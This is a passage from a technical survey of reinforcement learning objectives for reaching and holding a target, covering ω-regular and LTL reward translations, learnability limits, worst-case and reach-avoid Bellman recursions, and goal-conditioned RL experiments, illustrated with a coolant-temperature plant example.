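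Hahn and colleagues' own method turns the formula into an achievement goal. After each accepting step, the run ends in success with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its chance of success. For the plant, the settling policy scores 0.6. The cycling policy can commit at the start of a seven-hour stretch, so its chance of success before the coolant leaves the band is at most 1 − ζ⁷. This bound is 0.79 for ζ = 0.8 and 0.52 for ζ = 0.9. It falls below 0.6 once ζ is above about 0.88, and the settling policy then ranks higher.

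Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite environment has a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, a policy that maximises the chance of the successful ending also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The threshold depends on how many accepting steps a policy can take before it settles into its long-run behaviour, and on how close the second-best policy comes to the best, so a designer needs to know the environment to work it out. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 is enough in theory.

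In practice, a low ζ can still mislead the learning agent. In a test with 41 states, one action led through a chain of accepting steps to a dead end, while another led to lasting success but had no accepting steps on the way. The agent had 20,000 attempts of 80 steps each. With a low ζ, it rated the two actions equally good and succeeded half the time. With a higher ζ, it chose the correct action and always succeeded.

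A high ζ delays the reward. With ζ = 0.9999, a successful run has on average 10,000 accepting steps before it ends. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore give rewards earlier, and show that the result is equivalent to a discounted return with what they call a biased discount. The cycling policy's score shows how a probability can equal a discounted sum, since

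1 − ζ⁷ = (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζ⁶).

The right-hand side is a reward of 1 − ζ for each of seven accepting steps, with discounting only from one accepting step to the next.

### Translations into average reward

The translations above need a parameter whose safe values depend on the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a translation to average reward can avoid this dependence, provided the reward function has memory. Without memory, such a translation is impossible in general, even if the designer knows every transition probability. The proof uses a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives elsewhere for ever has the same average reward as a car that never visits, because one visit has no effect on a long-run average.

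The paper constructs a reward with memory for any ω-regular objective and any finite environment, without using the transition probabilities. The memory records the automaton's state and every kind of transition seen so far. The reward function uses this record to find sets of states in which the agent could stay for ever and satisfy the formula, along with an action to take in each state. The agent receives 1 per step while it is in such a set and keeps to those actions. If it deviates, it receives 0 until it discovers a new transition.

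For the plant, the cycling policy would earn rewards for a limited time at most, so its average would be 0, while the settling policy could still average 0.6. The paper proves that no policy's average reward is higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the best average equals the best probability. If a policy's average is within 0.01 of the best, its probability of satisfying the formula is therefore also within 0.01 of the best. The main drawback is that the memory can grow exponentially with the number of possible transitions.

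Kazemi and colleagues use a smaller memory but cover fewer goals and environments. They require goals for which a successful course of events stays successful when any finite beginning is added to it. "Eventually", "again and again" and "eventually for good" meet this condition, but "always" doesn't, because the added beginning can contain a violation. They also require that the agent can get from every state to every other state under some policy, which excludes a plant that can trip permanently. In environments that meet this requirement, the best policy satisfies a goal of this kind with probability 0 or 1.

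Their agent receives 1 for each accepting step and can reset the automaton to its starting state for a penalty. In the plant, a reset means withdrawing a failed commitment. The cycling policy would have to reset about once every ten hours, so with a penalty of c its average reward would be about 0.7 − c/10, which is negative when c is greater than 7.

Kazemi and colleagues consider policies that choose each action from only the current states of the environment and the automaton. They prove that, for a large enough penalty, the best such policy also satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. The required penalty depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting for ever, which the designer may not know.

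The restriction to such policies matters because an agent with unlimited memory could stay in the band for one hour and reset, then for two hours and reset, then for three, and so on. The penalties would become so rare that its average reward would equal that of an agent that never resets, but it would never stay in the band permanently.

### What finite data cannot guarantee

A correct translation doesn't ensure that an agent can learn the goal from limited data. Yang and colleagues ask when a learning algorithm can be probably approximately correct (PAC). Given any margin and confidence level, such an algorithm finds, with at least that confidence, a policy whose success probability is within that margin of the best. The amount of data it needs may depend on the margin, the confidence level and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

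They prove that an LTL formula allows this guarantee in all finite environments if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "In band for the next 100 hours" meets this condition, but none of the four statements in the table does.

The proof compares two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. Suppose an operator can choose between two valve settings. Each hour, one setting has a chance p of bringing the plant into a condition where the coolant stays in its band for ever, and the other has a chance p of causing a permanent trip. Otherwise nothing changes. The operator doesn't know which setting is which, and can do no better than guess until one of the events occurs. For a small margin and a confidence of 1 − δ, the number of trials N must satisfy

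N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For 90 per cent confidence, this is about 1,600 trials when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be smaller still, no fixed number of trials is enough for every environment.

The theorem doesn't imply that learning fails in any particular plant. Yang and colleagues point out that an algorithm can have a guarantee if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in the environment. For a well-designed reactor, that probability is hard to know because the decisive events are failures that engineers have made as rare as possible. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, existing algorithms needed far more samples as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

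*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves a weaker result, that an agent can learn these goals in the limit. Its algorithm solves a series of problems with discount factors of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with increasing accuracy. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some point is optimal, but the proof puts no bound on when that point comes. Average reward has no PAC guarantee either, so translating a formula into average reward can't provide one.

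Discounted rewards allow PAC guarantees because the distant future has little effect on them. The 2023 paper on computably continuous objectives, according to its title, extends such guarantees to a broad class of continuous objectives. As shown in the discussion of Wyeth and Hutter's work, a discounted count of hours in the band is continuous, but "in band for ever" is not.

All these results assume the agent observes the full state. With only partial observations, finding a policy for ω-regular goals is undecidable in general, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *REBA*.

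### A reward for reaching and staying

Many robotics researchers train agents in episodes of limited length, so they don't need statements about an endless future. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) defines four types of requirement for such tasks. "Achieve p" means that p holds at some step, and "ensure p" that it holds at every step. "Conquer p" means that p holds from some step until the end of the episode. "Encourage p" means that p should hold as often as possible, but the task doesn't fail if this requirement isn't met.

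"Conquer" is "eventually for good" applied to a finite episode, which makes it much weaker. If p holds at the last step, then it holds from that step until the end, so the agent passes the test for "conquer" exactly when it is at its target at the end, even if it has only just arrived.

The agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for every step at the target, so it has an incentive to arrive early and stay, which is more than the test requires. However, a failed episode can score higher than a successful one. In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that spends the first 90 steps in the band and the last 10 outside it scores 90 but fails the test. An agent that enters the band at step 51 and stays scores 50 and passes. This conflict disappears if some policy reaches the target as early as possible and is certain to stay there, because that policy gets the highest score and also passes.

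Berducci and colleagues consider this reward ineffective for complex tasks, because the agent gets no guidance until it first reaches the target. They therefore add a potential, a number that measures how well the current state meets all the requirements. Safety has priority over the target, and the target has priority over comfort. With one requirement of each kind, and scores s, t and c between 0 and 1, the potential is

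s + st + stc.

At the plant, the safety requirement could be pressure below its limit, the target could be coolant temperature within its band, and the comfort requirement could be gentle valve movements. If the pressure is safe, the valve movements are gentle and the coolant scores 0.5 for being close to its band, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The potential rises to 3 once the coolant is in its band. If the pressure exceeds its limit, s is 0 and so is the potential, whatever the coolant temperature.

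At each step, the agent receives the change in potential as well as the basic reward. The changes over an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so an agent can't collect extra reward by repeatedly approaching the band and retreating. Berducci and colleagues conclude that the added rewards do not change which policy is optimal. For episodes without discounting, this holds only if the final potential is the same for every policy. The designer can ensure this by setting the potential to zero when the episode ends.

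They tested the method on five simulated tasks: driving a car around a track, following another car, landing a spacecraft near an obstacle, and walking on two legs over easy and difficult ground. To compare rewards with different scales, they used a separate measure that gives 1 for safety, 0.5 for reaching the target and up to 0.25 for comfort. They report that their agents learned to meet the task requirements faster than agents trained with other rewards, and behaved more comfortably. Rewards that added up the requirements using fixed weights did worse when the weights were poorly chosen. The driving policies also worked on small physical race cars. The target in the basic driving task was to complete one lap, so success there didn't require the agent to hold a state after reaching it.

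## Objectives that do not add rewards over time

When an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, the return from any state is the present reward plus the discounted return from the next state. An agent that has a value for each next state can therefore choose an action by looking one step ahead instead of comparing every possible future. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of recursive rule a Bellman equation, and it doesn't require addition. The smallest number in a list is the smaller of the first number and the smallest of the rest, so an agent can also plan step by step to make the worst moment of a run as good as possible.

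### Planning for the worst moment

Let the safety margin q be the number of degrees between the coolant and the nearer edge of its band, counted as negative outside the band. The margin is 5 at 300 °C, 2 at 303 °C and −1 at 306 °C. A worst-case objective scores a run by its smallest margin. If the plant has no randomness, the best possible score V from a state s satisfies

V(s) = min{q(s), max V(s′)},

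where the maximum is over the next states s′ that the agent can choose. If V(s) is positive, some policy keeps the coolant in the band for ever.

Suppose the coolant is at 303 °C because the main pump is dirty. The operator can leave it there indefinitely or have the pump cleaned. During cleaning, a reserve tank keeps the coolant at 300 °C for an hour and then runs dry, and the coolant spends the next hour at 306 °C. The clean pump then holds it at 300 °C forever.

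| State | Margin | Possible next states | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, 303 °C | 2 | Warm, Tank | 2 |
| Tank, 300 °C | 5 | Hot | −1 |
| Hot, 306 °C | −1 | Clean | −1 |
| Clean, 300 °C | 5 | Clean | 5 |

The agent can first estimate each state's value as its margin, which ranks the tank (5) above staying warm (2). Applying the recursion once lowers the tank's value to min(5, −1) = −1, because the hot hour has to follow. Applying it again changes no values, so the agent holds the coolant at 303 °C.

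An agent that maximises the discounted sum of margins would clean the pump. With γ = 0.9, holding scores 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and cleaning scores 2 + 4.5 − 0.81 + 36.45 = 42.1, because the many good hours after the hot one outweigh it. If the reward is instead 1 for each hour in the band and 0 for each hour outside it, holding scores 10 and cleaning scores 9.2, so the agent would hold, as it would under the worst-case objective.

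A penalty can also correct the sum of margins. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, under its assumptions, that any large enough penalty for failure produces controllers that are safe and optimal among safe controllers. The penalty must make leaving the viability kernel (the set of states from which the agent can stay safe) immediately worse than staying inside. In the pump example, the extra penalty for the hot hour must exceed about 27 when γ is 0.9 and about 297 when γ is 0.99. The worst-case recursion needs no such penalty, but the designer still has to define the margin.

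### What the worst moment leaves out

A worst-case score depends only on the worst moment. Suppose a compulsory daily test raises the coolant to 304 °C. No policy can then score above 1, and the agent gains nothing by keeping the error below 4 degrees for the rest of the day.

Like the flag, a worst-case score by itself gives the agent no reason to return to the band after an excursion. One proof in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that always moves to the next state with the highest value. An agent following this policy would recover, because the clean state has a value of 5. But the policy doesn't help with the daily test, since every state with an error below 4 degrees has the same value of 1.

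One answer is to rule out unsafe policies by their worst case, then choose among the rest by their summed reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a learning rule that converges, under certain conditions, to the highest return available to any safe policy. The guarantee requires a large enough parameter in the rule, and in some environments no finite value is enough. The method also brings back the sum, with its discount factor and trade-offs, for all decisions within the safe set.

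### Why discounting returns

Learning algorithms usually start from arbitrary estimates instead of the true margins, and the recursion above can leave errors in those estimates uncorrected. In the warm state, the recursion becomes V = min{2, max(V, −1)}, which is true for any V from −1 to 2. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0 therefore never reaches the correct value of 2.

Researchers restore a single solution by mixing in the present margin at every step:

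V(s) = (1 − γ)q(s) + γ min{q(s), max V(s′)}.

Holding the coolant at 303 °C now has a value of exactly 2. However, the discount factor can make a state look safe when it isn't. If the tank lasts k hours before the unavoidable hot hour, the state at the start of those k hours has the value 5 − 6γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is −0.4 for k = 1 but +0.14 for k = 2, so the sign is already wrong two hours ahead. With γ = 0.99 and k = 300, the value is 4.7, higher than the 2 for coolant that stays in the band for ever.

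The error disappears in the limit as γ approaches 1. Sharpless and colleagues cite a proof of this from *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments with simulated robots, they raised γ from 0.995 to at least 0.999 during training. At 0.999, the value in the tank example has the right sign up to 182 hours before the excursion. A worst-case objective avoids adding rewards, but the usual algorithm for learning it still requires the designer to choose a horizon.

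### The best moment

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an objective that scores a run by its best moment. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, train agents to maximise the largest discounted reward in an episode. Earlier methods replaced the sum in the Bellman equation with a maximum, which works only without randomness.

Their counterexample has two steps. The first always gives a reward of 6. In the second, policy A gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, and policy B gives 9 or 7 with equal probability. The expected largest reward is 9 under A and 8 under B. A's figure is 9 because the largest reward is still 6 when the second step gives 0. The simple recursion averages the second step's rewards before comparing them with the first, so it computes max(6, 6) = 6 for A and max(6, 8) = 8 for B, and wrongly selects B.

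The same mistake in a worst-case objective can make a risky policy look safe. Suppose the coolant's margin is 2 this hour and 5 the next. In the third hour, one policy leads to a margin of 5 or −1 with equal probability, and another leads to 1.5 for certain. The expected worst margin is 0.5 for the first policy and 1.5 for the second. A recursion that averages the third-hour margins before taking the minimum gives 2 and 1.5, so it ranks the first policy higher even though the coolant has an even chance of leaving the band under it.

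Veviurko and colleagues solve the problem by adding the best reward so far to the state. The agent can then judge a gamble by what it would keep if the gamble failed. They prove that a Bellman-like equation holds for this extended state even with randomness. Adding the worst margin so far solves the same problem for a worst-case objective, as discussed earlier for Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom.

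Veviurko and colleagues tested their maximum-reward method in a simulated maze where the agent rolls a ball to a goal. In one series of tests, the agent received rewards only in every k-th cell along the way, with larger rewards nearer the goal. The maximum-reward agents learned to reach the goal for every k from 1 to 4. Agents that summed rewards tended to stop in a cell with a small reward when k was larger, even though the researchers had tuned the rewards for them. In two tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, a standard algorithm failed to learn, while its maximum-reward version succeeded.

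Part of their explanation is that an agent scored on its best reward so far has no incentive to stay where it earned that reward. Leaving can't lower its score, so it is free to look for something better. This helps the agent reach a state but gives it no reason to hold one. If the reward is the coolant's margin, a plant that touches 300 °C once and then boils scores 5, while one that stays at 301 °C forever scores 4. The tests also counted an episode as a success if the agent reached the goal at any time, so they didn't measure whether it stayed there.

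### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

A plant that starts cold has to reach its operating temperature without exceeding its pressure limit. Let r be a score that is positive when the temperature is on target, and let q now be the pressure margin. The reach-avoid recursion combines a maximum for the target with a minimum for the danger:

V(s) = min{q(s), max{r(s), max V(s′)}}.

At each step, the agent can either count the current state as its arrival or continue towards a better one. Either way, the value can't exceed the current pressure margin. The value is positive if and only if the agent can reach the target without first exceeding the pressure limit. The designer has to put temperature and pressure on a common scale. Changing the units can't turn success into failure, but it can change which successful policy scores highest.

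The recursion does not constrain what happens after the agent reaches the target. Suppose fast heating reaches the target with a score of 5 and keeps a pressure margin of at least 4 on the way, but the pressure then inevitably rises 1 unit above its limit. Slow heating reaches the target with a score of 3 and keeps a pressure margin of at least 2 for ever. The reach-avoid values are 4 for fast heating and 2 for slow heating, so the agent chooses fast heating.

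Sharpless and colleagues call the stricter task reach-always-avoid. It scores a run by the smaller of two numbers, the best target score at any time and the worst safety margin at any time. They prove that an agent can solve it in two stages:

1. For each state, compute A(s), the best worst-case pressure margin from that state onwards.
2. Solve the reach-avoid problem with min{r(s), A(s)} in place of r(s).

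Each option's score is the smaller of two values, one for arriving now and one for the safety available afterwards. Fast heating scores min(5, −1) = −1 and slow heating scores min(3, 2) = 2, so the agent chooses slow heating.

The other task, reach-reach, requires the agent to visit two targets in either order. For each target, the agent first computes the best score it can achieve from every state. It then looks for a state that scores well on one target and from which it can still reach the other.

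In both tasks, planning for each requirement separately isn't enough. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a person with a bat standing near a friend who is holding a piñata. From some positions, the person can hit the piñata or avoid ever hitting the friend, but can't do both. The value computed for each requirement alone indicates that success is possible, even though the combined task is impossible.

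As *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains, every temporal-logic formula has a numerical score called its robustness. For "always in band" the robustness is the smallest margin during the run, and for "eventually in band" it is the largest. These scores can rank degrees of success, which the formula's truth value can't. For any given run, the robustness of "hit the piñata and never hit the friend" is the smaller of the scores for its two parts. When planning a run, however, the best achievable robustness can be lower than the best score for either part alone.

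The agent may also need memory. In one of Sharpless and colleagues' examples, a robot would rather not cross a cone but has to cross it to reach the target. Whether it should cross depends on whether it has already been to the target, which can't be determined from its present position. Sharpless and colleagues add the best target score so far and the worst safety margin so far to the state, and prove that in an environment without randomness, remembering more of the history can't improve the result.

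### From reaching to holding

Reach-always-avoid still doesn't require the agent to hold the target. A plant that touches 300 °C and then cools to 250 °C succeeds, provided its pressure stays safe. To express "eventually in band for good", a designer can apply the same kind of decomposition to the band itself. Let V(s) be the worst-case value for the band, as in the pump-cleaning table. The agent then looks for the state with the highest V that it can reach:

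W(s) = max{V(s), max W(s′)}.

For the warm state, W is 5, because cleaning the pump leads to a state from which the coolant stays at 300 °C for ever. Holding the coolant at 303 °C is better under "always in band", while cleaning the pump is better under "eventually in band for good", despite the hot hour. In a plant without randomness, the designer can state both goals without a sum or an automaton.

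The second goal has no deadline, so an agent that doesn't discount could postpone the cleaning for ever. Discounting helps by lowering the score for delay. In the discounted version of this recursion with γ = 0.9, cleaning now scores 3.67 and cleaning an hour later scores 3.51.

### Tests of the combined objectives

Sharpless and colleagues built their decompositions into a version of proximal policy optimisation called DOHJ-PPO. In a small grid world, agents trained on the ordinary reach-avoid objective reached the target but could end up where a later collision was inevitable. Agents trained on the reach-always-avoid objective reached the target and stayed safe afterwards.

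The main tests used four simulated environments:

- Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to pass under a ceiling and bring its head to a target without diving or falling over
- an F-16 jet that has to fly through a target area and then turn away from a wall directly ahead
- SafetyGym, where a vehicle has to drive to a target among eight obstacles
- HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that has to clear an obstacle on the way to its target and avoid another beyond it

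Each environment also had a reach-reach version with two targets. Of the ten comparison methods, four handle constraints through penalties or related terms in the objective, three are earlier methods based on worst or best moments, and three are based on temporal logic or multiple objectives.

Across 1,000 runs in each environment, DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task. Most other methods often met one of the two requirements but met both much less often. In the 2025 version of *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which covered only the Hopper and the F-16, two of the three constrained methods never reached both targets.

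Since the theory assumes no randomness, Sharpless and colleagues also added noise to HalfCheetah's movements. On reach-always-avoid, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was 8 to 22 per cent above the next best method's until the noise became so strong that all methods did equally badly. On reach-reach, it led by over 30 per cent in every noise setting but one, where it led by over 15 per cent. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they don't show how reliably the method learns.

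The experiments support DOHJ-PPO's whole training method, not the objective alone. While the agent learns the combined task, it also practises avoiding danger separately, starting from states it visited during the combined task. Without this choice of starting states, the method did no better than standard constrained methods. None of the tasks required the agent to hold a target after reaching it.

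### Planning without a reward function

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) proposes removing the reward function. The designer specifies goals and constraints, and the agent computes how likely it is to reach each goal before violating a constraint. Bodily needs become extra state variables with limits. In the main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. The badger's state includes its position, its hydration and the items it has collected.

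Let f₁ be the probability that the agent achieves the goal at the present step without violating a constraint, and f₂ the probability that it does neither. The best chance of success, κ, satisfies

κ(s) = max [f₁ + f₂ × expected κ(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions. The agent also records where and when each policy is likely to end, in success or failure. Timing matters because the badger's hydration falls as it walks. Suppose it has water for 10 steps, its friend is 14 steps away, and a lake is 6 steps away and 9 steps from the friend. The direct route fails. If the badger drinks at the lake, it leaves with water for 10 steps and arrives with one to spare.

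In one example, the agent's temperature must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The agent would overheat if it crossed a hot region directly, so it first goes to a cold region to cool down. It then has to re-enter the hot region, closer to its goal, before it freezes.

Planning over every combination of position, hydration and temperature quickly becomes impractical. For example, 1,000 positions and 50 levels of each need give 2.5 million combinations. Ringstrom and Schrater instead compute each trip using positions alone and forecast each need separately over the time the trip takes. This works when the needs change predictably during a trip, whatever path the agent follows. The agent then searches for a sequence of trips that keeps every need within its limits.

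That search can still grow exponentially. In another example, an agent has to repeat a three-part task ten times. Choosing among three trips at each of the 30 stages gives 3³⁰ possible sequences, about 200 trillion. Adding the whole task as a fourth action shortens the plan to ten choices, which leaves about a million sequences.

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that adding rewards into one value loses information about which events occurred. In their example, a badger's plan has a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.7 chance of violating a constraint, while a value of 0.3 in an ordinary reward problem could come from many mixtures of rewards and penalties. Their method keeps more information, but its recursion has the same form as a Bellman equation with f₁ as the reward and f₂ as a discount factor that depends on the state and action. Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows such discount factors,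 so the chance of success is still an expected sum.

The recursion also works only if the agent can complete the goal. If an operator just wants the coolant to stay in its band forever, success never occurs at any step, so f₁ is always 0. Every policy then has κ = 0, and the algorithm treats the task as infeasible. The designer would have to substitute a goal with an end, such as reaching hour 500 within the band. Ringstrom and Schrater add that the basic method can make agents too cautious, because any chance of violating a constraint lowers the chance of success.

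Without reward, an agent needs another way to choose its goals. Ringstrom and Schrater use empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions can carry about the resulting states. If there is no randomness, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. If a key raises that number from 2 to 8, empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3. A badger that dies of thirst can bring about only one outcome, so its empowerment falls to 0, which gives a living badger a reason to drink.

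The agent chooses the plan with the largest expected gain in empowerment, so it still ranks outcomes by a number and averages that number over chance. A designer could use each gain as a reward, and an agent maximising expected reward would choose the same plan. Ringstrom and Schrater reply that the agent derives this number from its own model of the world instead of receiving it from outside. That may help explain where an agent's goals come from, but the agent still maximises the number's expected value.

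Empowerment also has no setpoint of its own. It gives the operator a reason to prevent a meltdown, which would leave little to control, but no reason to prefer 300 °C to 302 °C unless the difference affects what the operator can do later. A designer who wants exactly 300 °C still has to specify it as a goal or a constraint.

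## Experiments on reaching and holding a target

A designer can also give the agent its setpoint as an input. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a target along with the current state, so an operator can ask the same trained agent for 300 °C today and 290 °C tomorrow. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Kaelbling.

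Each training episode usually starts with a newly drawn target. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) notes that the agent gets little or no useful reward unless it comes close to that target. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which presents JaxGCRL, a set of simulated robot tasks, uses a reward of 1 when the agent is within a specified distance of the target and 0 otherwise.

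An untrained agent may never come that close, so every attempt earns 0 and it has nothing to learn from. Relabelling solves this by changing the target after the attempt. If the agent aimed for 300 °C and ended at 280 °C, the training program stores this as a successful attempt to reach 280 °C. After many such attempts, the agent has examples of reaching a wide range of temperatures.

The new target can be the last state of the attempt or any other state the agent reached, and the choice affects what the agent learns. If the coolant passed through 280 °C while heating rapidly, relabelling the attempt with 280 °C as its target gives an example of passing through a target. If the coolant stayed at 280 °C for twenty minutes, the relabelled attempt also gives examples of staying at the target.

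### Whether the attempt ends on arrival

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every minute the coolant is off target, with γ = 0.99. Fast heating reaches 300 °C after 20 minutes, holds it for one minute, then overshoots and never returns. Slow heating takes 30 minutes to reach 300 °C and then stays there forever.

| Scoring | Fast heating | Slow heating |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends on arrival | −18.2 | −26.0 |
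| Episode continues | −99.2 | −26.0 |

If the episode ends on arrival, the return depends only on the arrival time, so the agent learns to heat fast. If the episode continues, the agent also loses reward for every minute after the overshoot, so slow heating is better.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in simulated robots. They start from an earlier method that estimates how likely the agent is to be still on its way after each number of steps. If T is the arrival time, the value of an action is

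−Σ γᵗ Pr(T > t).

This formula assumes that the episode ends on arrival. The simulation runs for 1,000 steps, but nothing after the first arrival affects the value.

With this method, a simulated humanoid reached its target in less than 40 per cent of episodes when its neural networks had four layers, and in 100 per cent when they had 32. It spent almost no time at the target at any depth, because it lunged at full speed and fell over on arrival. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target improved from about 40 to 90 per cent, but hit the cube so hard that it slid past. A four-legged robot called Ant also overshot, but it could turn round and come back, and spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps at its target. Ignoring what happens after arrival therefore matters most when an overshoot is hard to reverse.

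As a remedy, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues count the agent as having arrived only after it spends k consecutive steps at the target. With k = 32, the humanoid learned to slow down as it approached, and the deepest network kept it at the target for nearly 600 steps. With k = 20, the arm learned to leave the cube at its target.

They also prove a lower bound on the time an agent spends at the target in an episode of H steps:

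expected time at target ≥ (1 − p)(H − expected steps needed to complete the stay).

Here p is the highest chance of being away from the target at any step after completing the k-step stay. In a test with 16-layer networks, p was about 1 for both robots at k = 1. For the arm, it fell to 0.30 at k = 4 and almost 0 at k = 32. For the humanoid, it was 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32. If the humanoid needed 200 steps on average to complete its stay, a p of 0.43 would mean it spent an average of at least 0.57 × 800 = 456 steps at the target.

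The proof doesn't show that a larger k makes p smaller. Staying at the target for k steps is still an achievement goal, so a robot that stood for 32 steps and then fell would meet it. The method works when an agent that can hold the target briefly can usually hold it for longer. It would fail with the reserve tank, which can keep the coolant in its band for 32 or 299 hours but then runs dry.

### Success and time near the goal

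The JaxGCRL benchmark reports success and time near the goal separately. An episode is a success if the agent reaches the goal at least once, and time near the goal is the number of steps the agent spends close to it. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for nine tasks, each with 1,000-step episodes and five training runs per method.

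The baseline is contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which trains a value estimate to distinguish the states that followed an action from states reached in other attempts. The proposed method, DCP, gives the policy the direction and distance to the target in the estimate's learned geometry. During training, the DCP agent also practises on waypoints, which are states it has visited before, and keeps each one as its target for 25 steps. In a variant called Direct-DCP, the agent practises on the final goal instead.

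| Task and method | Episodes that reach the goal | Steps near goal, all episodes | Steps near goal, successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant U-Maze, CRL | 40.8% | 261 | 640 |
| Ant U-Maze, DCP | 55.0% | 238 | 433 |
| Humanoid U-Maze, DCP | 8.4% | 3.6 | 43 |
| PusherHard, DCP | 47.7% | 281 | 589 |
| PusherHard, Direct-DCP | 69.0% | 247 | 358 |

The last column is the time near the goal divided by the success rate, since unsuccessful episodes contribute no steps. In the Ant maze, DCP reached the goal more often than CRL but spent less time there, although both measures are uncertain enough that the order could change with more training runs. The humanoid rarely reached its goal, and when it did, it stayed for an average of 43 steps out of 1,000.

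PusherHard, in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, gives clearer evidence. Direct-DCP's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than DCP's. But after first reaching the goal, DCP kept the cylinder there for 66 per cent of the remaining steps, compared with 39 per cent for Direct-DCP. In a version with more distant targets, the figures were 61 and 36 per cent. In both tasks, every DCP run kept the cylinder at the goal for a higher percentage of the remaining steps than any Direct-DCP run.

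Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the longer stays to the waypoints. An agent that reaches a waypoint before its 25 steps are over has to stay there for the remaining steps, and relabelling turns the record into examples of holding a target. The comparison suggests that waypoints contribute, but it doesn't show whether they do so by giving the agent practice in staying or through other effects, such as leading it to different parts of the environment.

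An agent can raise its average time near the goal by arriving more often, arriving earlier or staying longer. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that a version of CRL that evaluates sequences of three actions spent 111 per cent more time at the goal than standard CRL, on average across 11 environments. This figure alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from staying longer.

An agent may also fail to stay because it doesn't recognise the target. *StopWatch* (2026) tested a robot policy that has to find a given kind of object and then choose to stop. With kinds of object absent from its training, the policy came within 0.25 metres of one in 76 per cent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 per cent, because it often went past without stopping. When the researchers gave the same policy information about whether the object was in view and how far away it was, its success rate rose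 to 89 per cent. Each training demonstration contained many examples of searching but only one of stopping. Stopping ends this task, so the test doesn't measure holding, but a controller that can't recognise its setpoint would have the same difficulty.

### Separate rewards for four kinds of goal

The number of steps an agent spends at a target doesn't distinguish one long stay from many short ones. A 2018 robot experiment measured both the number of steps and how they were divided into stays. The experiment was part of a proposal to give maintenance, approach, avoidance and achievement goals separate reward functions.

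For a maintenance goal, the robot received a reward of 1 whenever its state was within a set distance of the target state and −1 otherwise. It received the approach reward for moving closer to the target state and the avoidance reward for moving or staying away from it. For an achievement goal, the robot had to produce a particular change from one step to the next, such as an increase in the speed of both wheels.

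The researchers tested these rewards on a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, in a walled arena five metres square. The robot's state consisted of its wheel speeds, its orientation and the readings of six proximity sensors. The researchers ran ten trials of 25,000 steps for each of 12 target states. To measure how well the robot maintained a target state, they counted the steps it spent there and its stays of at least two steps, and recorded the average and longest stay lengths.

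When the robot's target was to reverse at high speed in a given direction, it spent an average of 888 steps at the target, with an average stay of 10 steps and a longest stay of 188. When the target was to reverse at low speed, the total was nearly the same, at 866 steps, but the average stay was 4 steps and the longest was 71. Total time alone would not show this difference in how long the robot held the target.

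No controller could have held these targets indefinitely, because the robot eventually met a wall. It then had to turn round and regain the target, much as Baral and colleagues' notion of maintenance allows. When the target was to be stationary beside a wall, the robot averaged three steps or fewer on target, because it was rarely in the right place to start learning. The step counts also include the robot's early trial and error, so they understate how well it could hold a target by the end.

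The approach reward was much easier to earn. The robot received it on 32 to 37 per cent of steps for every target, even when the target was a combination of sensor readings the researchers considered impossible. The robot could therefore earn this reward regularly without ever reaching or holding its target.

### The probability of being at the target

Some goal-conditioned methods have no explicit reward, and instead maximise the probability that the agent will be at its target at a random future time. Suppose the program draws a step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, step 0 has a probability of 0.01, each later step is 1 per cent less likely than the one before, and the average is step 99. The probability of being at the target at the drawn step is

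Σ (1 − γ)γᵗ Pr(at target at step t).

Let rₜ be 1 if the agent is at the target at step t and 0 otherwise. The expected value of rₜ is the probability of being at the target then, so the expression equals

(1 − γ) × expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

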